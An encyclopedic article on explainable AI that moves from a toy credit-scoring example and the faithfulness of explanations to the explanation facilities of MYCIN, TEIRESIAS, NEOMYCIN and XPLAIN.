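# Explainable AI: its history, methods and aims from expert systems to language models

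## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

Explainable AI, usually shortened to XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable reasons for what AI systems do. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), an attempt to fit the field's methods into one framework, begins with a loan applicant turned down by a credit-scoring system and a patient who learns that a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. Both want to know why the system reached its decision, whether the decision is fair, and what they could change to get a different one.

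Researchers began working on explanation in the 1970s with expert systems, programs such as the medical adviser MYCIN that reason with hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Interest faded after the mid-1980s and returned when models learned from data became powerful and hard to interpret. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. The abbreviation caught on after DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, used it to name a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021.

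### Hand-written rules and learned models

*A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert system as a knowledge base of rules, an interpreter that applies them to a case, and an interface for the user's questions. In principle, anyone can find out what such a program will do by reading its knowledge base.

A toy credit score has the same virtue. Suppose a lender writes down this formula and approves anyone who reaches 20:

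score = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab

Here a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 for a long credit history and 0 for a short one. The last term adds 6 points only when the applicant has both. There are four possible cases.

| Steady job | Long credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 12 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 14 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 22 | Approve |

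Now suppose the lender trains a neural network instead of writing a formula. The lender collects records of old loans, including who repaid, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the records. The finished network might produce the same four scores, but nobody could find a line in it that awards 6 points for a job and a history together. Representations in such models are mostly distributed, as Confalonieri and colleagues put it, and the processing runs through many parallel channels. The effect of a steady job is spread over many numbers, each of which also contributes to other effects. This hardly matters with two yes-or-no inputs, because the table above describes everything the network can do, but with thirty such inputs the table would need more than a billion rows.

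A learned model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow it by inspection. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also used "black box" for models that a company keeps secret. The toy formula would be a black box in that sense if the lender refused to publish it, and publishing it would solve the problem without any research.

Hand-written rules aren't always easy to understand either. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that the rules in expert systems grew so complex that users could not easily understand them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a stricter test, called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The toy score passes because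 a person can work through it in seconds. A very long rule list or a very deep decision tree fails, and Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network might be easier to work through than either.

### One refusal, several correct answers

An applicant with a steady job and a short credit history scores 14. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

The lender could give a trace explanation, which repeats the arithmetic. The applicant started with 10 points, gained 4 for the job and none for the history or the combination, and so fell 6 points short. Or the lender could give a counterfactual explanation, which names the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. With a long history, the same applicant would have scored 22.

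The applicant might also ask how much each input counted. Such an answer is called a feature attribution, and here different answers can be correct. Compared with someone who has neither a job nor a history, the applicant gained 4 points from the job. Compared with someone who has both, the applicant lost 8 points because of the short history. The formula seems to give history only 2 points, but the applicant also misses the 6 points given for having both. Each figure depends on a baseline, the reference case used to measure the contribution, and the formula does not determine which baseline to use.

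Which true answer is best depends mostly on who is asking. Confalonieri and colleagues report a finding from the social sciences that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and want one or two causes, not all of them. The applicant is probably best served by hearing that the credit history was too short, while a programmer who suspects a mistake in the code needs the whole sum. Beaudouin and colleagues make the same point with a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Engineers investigating the failure need a detailed record of the car's processing, but the driver only needs to know, immediately, that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

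All of these answers are local explanations, because they concern one applicant. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, for example that the lender approves only people who have both a steady job and a long history. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan as its example of a local question, and suggests that global understanding matters more to someone looking for bias or doing science. A regulator who suspects that the lender shuts out young people, few of whom can have a long history, will learn little from one refusal letter.

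None of this shows whether the lender ought to score people this way. A justification would have to include the reason a long history should be worth 8 points to someone with a job and 2 to someone without, and the formula does not contain it. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), identified the same problem in the expert systems of the time. Their explanation routines translated the program's code, or a record of its run, into English, so they could report what the program had done but not why it was reasonable. Programmers need the knowledge behind a rule to write it, but that knowledge never enters the code.

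A learned model's output may rest only on a pattern in the data, not on any person's reasoning. Lipton retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Such patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have taken that treatment away. An accurate trace of the model's calculation would have shown the asthma term lowering the risk, but it would not have justified treating those patients as low-risk.

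### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Developers can make a learned model explainable in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. Or they can apply a separate method to a finished opaque model without changing it, which produces a post hoc explanation. Many post hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and that people can read instead. For the toy score, the rule "approve if the applicant has both a job and a history" is a surrogate that reproduces every decision. But it leaves out the scores, so it doesn't distinguish an applicant who missed by 6 points from one who missed by 10.

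Rudin objected to this practice because a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. For example, courts use models to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the outputs fairly well with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. A judge who took that rule as a description of the model would wrongly believe that the model used race. Rudin concluded that people should use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. She reported that three short rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

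That advice has worked better for some kinds of data than for others. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where developers can build them. They add that nobody knows how to design interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available. A lender with a table of meaningful facts about each applicant can choose an interpretable model, an option that chatbot developers don't have.

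Researchers disagree about how "interpretability" and "explainability" are related. Zhong finds three positions in the literature: that explainability depends on interpretability, that interpretability depends on explainability, and that the two words mean the same thing. Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms and observe that data scientists tend to write "interpretability" where policy documents use "explainability". In 10 of the 15 interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), people from industry and universities took interpretability to mean understanding the model's internals, regardless of the particular output. Rudin and Moshkovitz and colleagues use the most practical convention, which keeps "interpretable" for models that a person can follow directly. "Explainable AI" then sometimes refers only to post hoc methods and sometimes, as in the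 name of the field, to everything the field covers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender's letter to the refused applicant gives low income as the reason, but the formula doesn't use income. The explanation is plausible, because lenders do care about income, but it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that researchers who confuse the two put others at risk. A judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a re-arrest prediction for the model's real grounds may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

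People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, however the question is worded. The problem is worse with language models because they produce fluent text about anything, including their own answers. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such an explanation can be coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that shaped the output. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and the results can vary by task and model.

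An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong standard. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation that is correct about the model but would require the applicant to be a different age.

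### Four aims and how to tell whether a system meets them

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, and the four standard purposes are debugging, legal compliance, trust and effective use. Different people want explanations for different purposes. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses a common scheme that divides these people into users, developers, affected parties, deployers (the organisations that put a system to work) and regulators. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their latest explanations were for, and let them choose several answers. Trust and understanding patterns in their data were each chosen by 20, debugging by 18 and compliance by only 3. Understanding patterns in data is more about the world than about the system.

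Developers want explanations that help them debug. An explanation does this if developers who have it find and repair more faults than developers who don't, which can be tested by planting faults in a model and counting how many each group repairs. In the toy case, a developer who sees that history earns 2 points for one applicant and 8 for another can ask whether the lender intended the difference. Faithfulness is essential here, because a developer misled by an explanation will try to repair something that was never broken.

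An explanation given for legal compliance matters to the person affected, the company that must answer for the decision, and the regulator or auditor who checks it. The law determines what counts as success. The CFPB, the US agency for consumer finance, says in its commentary on the credit rules that a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An auditor can test that by comparing the refusal letter with the model. A letter that gives "length of credit history" as the reason would pass, while one that gives "insufficient income" would fail. The commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender could comply fully without mentioning the 8 points.

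Users want grounds for relying on a system and affected people want grounds for accepting its decisions, but a rise in trust is weak evidence that an explanation has provided them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites an experiment in which empty explanations raised reported trust about as much as real ones. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's real trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure people's trust, change how good the model really is, for instance by handicapping it, and then measure trust again. If the lender secretly added random points to every score and the loan officers' trust did not change, the explanations had only reassured them. On this account, well-founded distrust of a bad model is also a success. The people in the experiment must also have something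 to lose, since without risk there is no trust to measure.

Effective use concerns people who make decisions with the system's help, such as loan officers and doctors. The measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters can compare people who see the output with an explanation against people who see only the output. A loan officer who learns that the short credit history caused the rejection, and who knows that the applicant has twenty years of good credit in another country, can overrule the score. Without the explanation, the officer would not know that the foreign credit mattered.

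An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights punctuation marks. Users would soon make better decisions with it, so it would pass the test of effective use, even though all the highlights give a false account of how the model reached its answers. A developer could not use it to debug the model, and an auditor would have to reject it.

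Researchers evaluate faithfulness far more often than they run studies with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers, the researchers claimed to have evaluated faithfulness, and 11% of the papers included a study with users. Of the 34 people in the survey, 15 said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

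## Replaying the rules: MYCIN and its WHY and HOW commands, 1973 to 1984

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose drugs to treat it. In a typed interview, the program asked about the patient and the laboratory cultures, then listed the organisms that might be responsible and recommended treatment. One excerpt in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* recommends only gentamicin to cover four possible organisms, with a dose based on the patient's weight. The prescribing doctor was responsible for the result and needed a way to check the program's reasoning.

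### Rules, certainty factors and goals

MYCIN had 200 if-then rules in 1975, by Shortliffe's count in *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978. Under Rule 009, one of the shortest, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (known to be true). In Shortliffe's example, a rule requires the organism to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, and these conditions have certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. The program takes the lowest, .6, as its certainty that all three are true. It multiplies that by the rule's own factor, .8, and concludes with certainty .48 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. If any condition had a certainty of .2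 or less, the rule would have failed.

These numbers look like probabilities, and the group started from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the group gradually gave up a purely probabilistic interpretation. A later analysis, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors*, showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. When MYCIN printed ".8" in an explanation, that was the number in the program, but it was much less clear what the number meant about the patient.

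The program worked backwards from goals, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could conclude something about identity and tried each in turn. If a premise mentioned something still unknown, such as the organism's family, finding that out became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it. Almost every question therefore came from one particular rule, which the program could identify when the question appeared.

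### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

Edward Shortliffe first used this property to find mistakes in the program. He added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule behind the current question in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's 1984 account of its own work, people at the weekly research meetings agreed that an English version of the rule would give a doctor some idea of why the question mattered. The group attached English phrases to the parts of the rules so that RULE could display a translation. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, this translation was the only explanation the program offered.

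At about the same time Gorry, an MIT researcher, published an essay that the MYCIN group came to regard as a landmark. Gorry's group had written a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure by decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of each action's possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that decision analysis helps only after someone has reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice. He expected more from the symbolic methods of AI. He listed three problems to solve first: identifying the concepts doctors use, developing language, and providing explanations. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions". The explanation had to proceed step by step in a doctor's terms, so that the expert could correct a wrong step or fact.

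Gorry was thinking of the experts who help build such programs, but the MYCIN group thought the same was true for doctors who would only consult one. RULE did not meet his standard because it displayed only a single rule.

Over the next two years, explanation became a major part of the project. Randall Davis joined and began TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let specialists inspect and extend MYCIN's rules. He replaced the RULE command with WHY and added HOW. A doctor could repeat WHY to follow the reasoning up to its final goal, and use HOW to follow it back down. Carli Scott, with help from William Clancey, expanded a separate facility for questions typed in English.

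### Following a question about a hospital infection

MYCIN's explanations depend on how the group wrote its rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a library of 60 primitives from which every rule is built. Each primitive has a template with blanks. The one for CONCLUDE has blanks for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise and the rule's certainty factor. MYCIN translates a rule into English by filling in the blanks in matching phrases.

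The templates also make the rules searchable. To find every rule that can identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the explanation program takes the rules that draw conclusions about identity and keeps those with NEISSERIA in the value slot. Nobody has to write an explanation for a new rule if it uses the existing primitives.

The explanations also depend on the history tree, a record that MYCIN builds during the consultation. Each node contains a goal and how the program pursued it, either by asking the doctor or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree shows whether it succeeded and, if it failed, why. When a rule creates a new goal, MYCIN places that goal below the rule in the tree.

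In a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. At that moment the relevant branch of the tree looks like this:

- Goal: the identity of the organism. Rule 003 could help, but it needs the organism's category.
  - Goal: the category. Rule 037 could help, but it needs to know where the patient caught the infection.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can settle this, so MYCIN asks.

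The doctor types WHY. Because the word could mean several things, MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the question, which is why it is important to determine whether the patient acquired this infection in hospital. It then prints the goal one level up, to determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037. It lists the conditions that already hold separately from the one still open. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. Rule 037 has a second conclusion, weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which MYCIN prints last because it is unrelated to the current goal.

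If the doctor enters WHY again, MYCIN explains that it needs the category to identify the organism through Rule 003. One of the rule's conditions already holds, because the blood culture came from a normally sterile source. The other compares the organism with known members of the category by their need for oxygen and their growth pattern. If at least one member matches, the rule gives strong evidence (.9) for each match as the organism's identity. The doctor can now see that answering the question about the hospital would help determine the category, which would narrow down the organism's identity.

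HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the rules that support it. MYCIN numbers every line, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN finds Rule 027 in the record. That rule gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen), and .8 was enough to establish the conclusion. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, prints almost the same exchange, but in its second step another rule supplies .2 *against* facultative. The total then falls to .6, because MYCIN subtracts evidence against a value but not evidence for a rival value.

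Finally the doctor types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain. MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

WHY and HOW make up what the group called the reasoning status checker, which works only during a consultation. The general question answerer takes questions in English, during the consultation or afterwards. It does no real grammatical analysis. It uses a dictionary of about 1,400 entries to replace words with standard synonyms, classifies the question using about 50 patterns, and passes it to a routine that handles only that type. The routine fills in an answer template with information from the rules or the history tree.

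This simple method could explain rejected conclusions as well as accepted ones. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules and the running certainty after each, .47, .55 and .74. When the user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus* and reported that the rule requires a round organism, while this one was a rod.

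### Faithful almost by construction

MYCIN's explanations were almost completely faithful without any special effort, because WHY translated the rule that the program was trying to apply, and HOW drew on the record of rules it had applied. There was no surrogate that might misdescribe the program. In Shortliffe's description of the 1975 system, for example, Rule 037 asks for an aerobic organism of uncertain identity and does not mention hospitals. When someone later rewrote the rule, its English explanation changed automatically.

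In *Explanation*, Davis ranks accuracy first among the design goals of TEIRESIAS, ahead of comprehensibility and ease of use. He admits he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive.

There were exceptions. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine, and a doctor who typed WHY during them could be shown confusing program operations. The specialists had sometimes ordered a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would seek certain facts first, but the rule did not record that they had done so. To describe future steps, HOW used separate code that simulated the rule interpreter, so a programmer who changed the interpreter had to change that code too.

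The most serious gap in MYCIN's explanations was in how it chose drugs. The final selection limited the number of drugs and their side effects, but much of it ran in LISP code that WHY and HOW could not read, so a doctor could trace the diagnosis much further than the prescription. Clancey worked on moving that code into rules so that the explanation routines could use it.

### Questions the rules could not answer

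According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN always translated WHY as a request for the rule in which the current goal appears and the goal that rule concludes about. A doctor might equally have meant "why ask that now?" or "why ask that instead of something else?", but MYCIN could not answer either question.

MYCIN also could not give a reason for believing a rule. Under one example rule in *Explanation*, a hospital infection with a gram-negative facultative rod is weak evidence (.2) for *Pseudomonas*. This is because certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of that fact. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar case from treatment, a rule that recommends carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, without including the reason, which is that the two drugs work better together against serious *Pseudomonas*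 infections. Such trace explanations without justification were central to Clancey's critique of MYCIN's rules.

The program also had no information about how much detail a particular person needed, so Davis tried to let users set the level themselves. He measured the length of each reasoning step as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, so that weaker inferences count as longer steps. A definition has a factor of 1 and so a length of zero. With natural logarithms, a rule with a factor of .9 has a length of about 0.1, and one with a factor of .2 has a length of about 1.6. TEIRESIAS scaled the total distance to the final goal to 10, so typing WHY 4 moved the user about two-fifths of the way up in one answer. A user who found the answer too compressed could type EXPLAIN to see the missing steps.

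Davis made only modest claims for the formula. The logarithm has no formal basis because certainty factors are not probabilities. The measure also does not account for what the reader already knows, so a rule that a doctor has used for years has the same length as an unfamiliar one with the same certainty factor.

### Repairing MYCIN with TEIRESIAS

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, showed how explanations could help a specialist repair the program. To create a fault, he deleted a rule from MYCIN, along with every reference to it, and then ran a case. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus* were missing.

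TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas*, the organism that should not have appeared, because experience had shown that such errors often share a cause with others. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced this conclusion and applies only when the organism's category is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but answered that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. One required a hospital infection, and the other required the gram stain to be unknown. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, which left a missing rule as the remaining possibility.

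The expert typed a new rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the site of the culture is normally sterile, then there is evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread the two conditions as four, translated them back into English, and let the expert correct them. It then compared the new rule with existing rules on the same subject. Most of those with conditions on the site and the infection also had one on how the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, and the expert accepted it. When MYCIN ran the same case again, it no longer listed *Pseudomonas* and it included both missing organisms. Once MYCIN had established the category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that had failed in the first run succeeded.

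The explanations made the expert's task much smaller. Specialists find it hard to write down everything they know, but here the expert only had to supply a rule that would reach one stated conclusion about one patient. However, the demonstration used a fault made to suit it, and the expert in the printed session is "Dr. Davis". Davis acknowledged that adding one rule at a time fits the late stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing. He did not compare how many faults experts found with and without the explanations.

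### What doctors wanted, and what explanations were for

Until it ran a survey, the group had only intuition to support its belief that doctors would insist on explanations. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published in December 1981, reported questionnaire responses from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire. Almost half of the sample had no experience with computers.

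The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that it should explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions (an average of 1.42), followed by portability (1.14). On average, they disagreed that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if the advice was very accurate.

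The survey is good evidence of what these doctors said they wanted. But nearly all of them had ties to universities, and Teach and Shortliffe warned that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole profession. The doctors also rated descriptions of programs, so the survey could not show whether explanations would improve their decisions.

By 1984 the group had five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists them as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users both need to understand what the system contains. Builders also need to find its faults, and users who learn something from a system are likely to come back to it. Acceptance means that potential users and managers find the system's reasoning sensible on test cases and so trust it on new ones. Persuasion means convincing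 a user that a particular conclusion is right. The group thought that doctors must understand a recommendation, and must sometimes be persuaded of it, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do.

The chapter closely links persuasion to acceptance and does not discuss any conflict with the other reasons. But persuasion conflicts with debugging whenever the advice is wrong, because an explanation for debugging should expose the mistake, while a persuasive one makes the doctor more likely to miss it. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and a faithful replay of good rules can be both. But when the advice depends on a rule with a certainty of .2, a designer who wants doctors to accept the advice has a reason to leave that rule out of the explanation.

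## From traces to justifications, 1977 to 1993

In the late 1970s William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanation program, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN could already translate any rule into English, so he expected the teaching program, GUIDON, to mostly reuse those explanations. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* he reports being surprised by how little they helped students. GUIDON could state a rule, but it couldn't justify the rule or explain why it should be considered at that point in the case.

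Clancey had run into the problem as a newcomer to the MYCIN project, which he joined in January 1975. By April he had written an essay about a single rule, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under 8 (under 7 in his later recollection). He knew what all the words in the rule meant but had no idea why it was correct.

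### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to children goes straight from the child's age to the prohibition. Clancey wrote out the steps in between. The drug settles in the child's growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not prescribe it. The program performed well without these steps because they are the same for every child.

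A rule's justification matters when the case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to protect their teeth also knows to break it when an infection might kill the child. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

Specialists could not always supply the missing steps. Clancey found that doctors very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using them. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since each link in the tetracycline chain can be broken into smaller ones, down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving an antibiotic come down to an undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, that needs no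 further explanation.

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype at Stanford to automate the choice of detail in explanations. According to *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004), it assigned measures of complexity and importance to rules and concepts, then selected what to include based on the user's expertise and how much detail they wanted.

A false justification can also help a student. Medical students learned to think of bacteria eating glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey still thought it a useful memory aid.

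### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support, and illustrated all three with Rule 543. The rule applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and only circumstantial evidence is available. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule lists *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as possible causes.

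Support is the reason to believe the rule. Here, the reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

Structure is the classification that connects the rule to other medical knowledge. Taking steroids is one of several ways to become a "compromised host", a patient whose immune defences are weakened. The three organisms are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN had no such classification, and its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

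Strategy is the plan that brings the rule to mind. A doctor may widen the search by asking whether anything has made this patient vulnerable to unusual organisms, which brings up steroids. The order of MYCIN's questions depended partly on the order of conditions within each rule and partly on the order in which people had typed in the rules. In Rule 543 the specialist put meningitis before bacterial infection, an unrecorded choice that made the program work from the general to the particular. MYCIN could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535, so a student would find no medical reason for that order.

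The alcoholism rule also requires the patient to be over 17. This condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but MYCIN stores it in the same form as the medical evidence.

Clancey describes a program that gave some justification for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each rule to a common sequence of events, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain.

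In 1981 Clancey and Letsinger described NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN's rules that mainly changed strategy and structure. Davis had already given MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to try other rules, but these were specific. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The principle behind this order, to consider common causes first, was not written anywhere in the system. NEOMYCIN's meta-rules state such principles without naming any disease, and a separate classification contains the medical content.

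Suppose NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis and has reached the meta-rule for pursuing unusual causes. It looks up the unusual causes of that disease, which are gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and pursues each in turn. A low white blood cell count would be relevant to the gram-negative rods, but the program first asks more broadly whether the patient is a compromised host, as an efficient doctor would. An explanation could now include this plan as well as the rule.

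Clancey compared several expert systems of the period and found that none of them represented the support for their rules, meaning the causal models or studies that would justify them.

### The Digitalis Advisor and its explanations

At MIT, Swartout was working on the same gap with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had built to help doctors adjust the dose of digitalis, a heart drug, to each patient. The toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others.

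In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. Swartout (1983) reports some of the exchanges in *XPLAIN*. One person asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Another could not tell whether "stable" kidney function meant normal function or function that was abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal and Swartout did not analyse them formally, but they convinced him that users wanted justifications that a program like this could not give.

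The easiest way to add explanations to a program is canned text, sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code. This works well for a small program, but the programmer must foresee every question, and the text and the code can change independently. If someone raises a threshold from 10 to 11 and forgets to update the sentence that mentions it, the program will keep printing the old number. The explanation is then no longer faithful to the code, and the program cannot detect the mismatch.

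The Digitalis Advisor avoided this by translating its own code into English, so its explanations always matched what it did. But they also included everything it did. When a patient had myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. The computer needed these lists for record-keeping, but a doctor would find them baffling. The important point was that the program would cut the dose by a third, which the doctor had to infer from the 0.67.

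The answers to "why?" had a different fault. When a user asked why the program was requesting the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was a step in checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy. This was accurate but left out the medical reason for checking calcium.

### How XPLAIN justified a lower dose

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of why it wrote each part. His system, XPLAIN, has five parts:

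- The writer is an automatic programmer, a program that produces other programs.
- The domain model contains medical facts, mainly about what causes what.
- The domain principles are general methods for using such facts in treatment.
- The refinement structure is a tree that the writer builds as it works, showing how it turned each general goal into more specific ones.
- The English generator uses this tree, together with the facts and principles behind it, to answer the doctor's questions.

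For digitalis, the writer starts from the goal of administering the drug. One subgoal is to anticipate toxicity, and the writer looks for a domain principle that can achieve this. It finds the common-sense principle of giving less of a drug if something about the patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. In XPLAIN, the principle includes a pattern with blanks, which matches a finding that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. It also includes a method, which is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise keep the dose unchanged.

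The writer then tries to fill in the blanks from the domain model. In the model, raised calcium in the blood increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. More digitalis does the same. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Raised calcium therefore fits the pattern, and the writer produces an instruction to reduce the digitalis if calcium is high. Low potassium and damage to the heart muscle also fit, so the writer produces an instruction for each.

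A patient may have more than one of these conditions, so the writer must work out how the program should combine the dose reductions. It checks in the domain model that none of the conditions causes another, since the program should not reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem, and that their effects are additive. Both checks succeed, so the writer puts the instructions in sequence. It makes each reduction a multiplication by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction might produce a negative dose.

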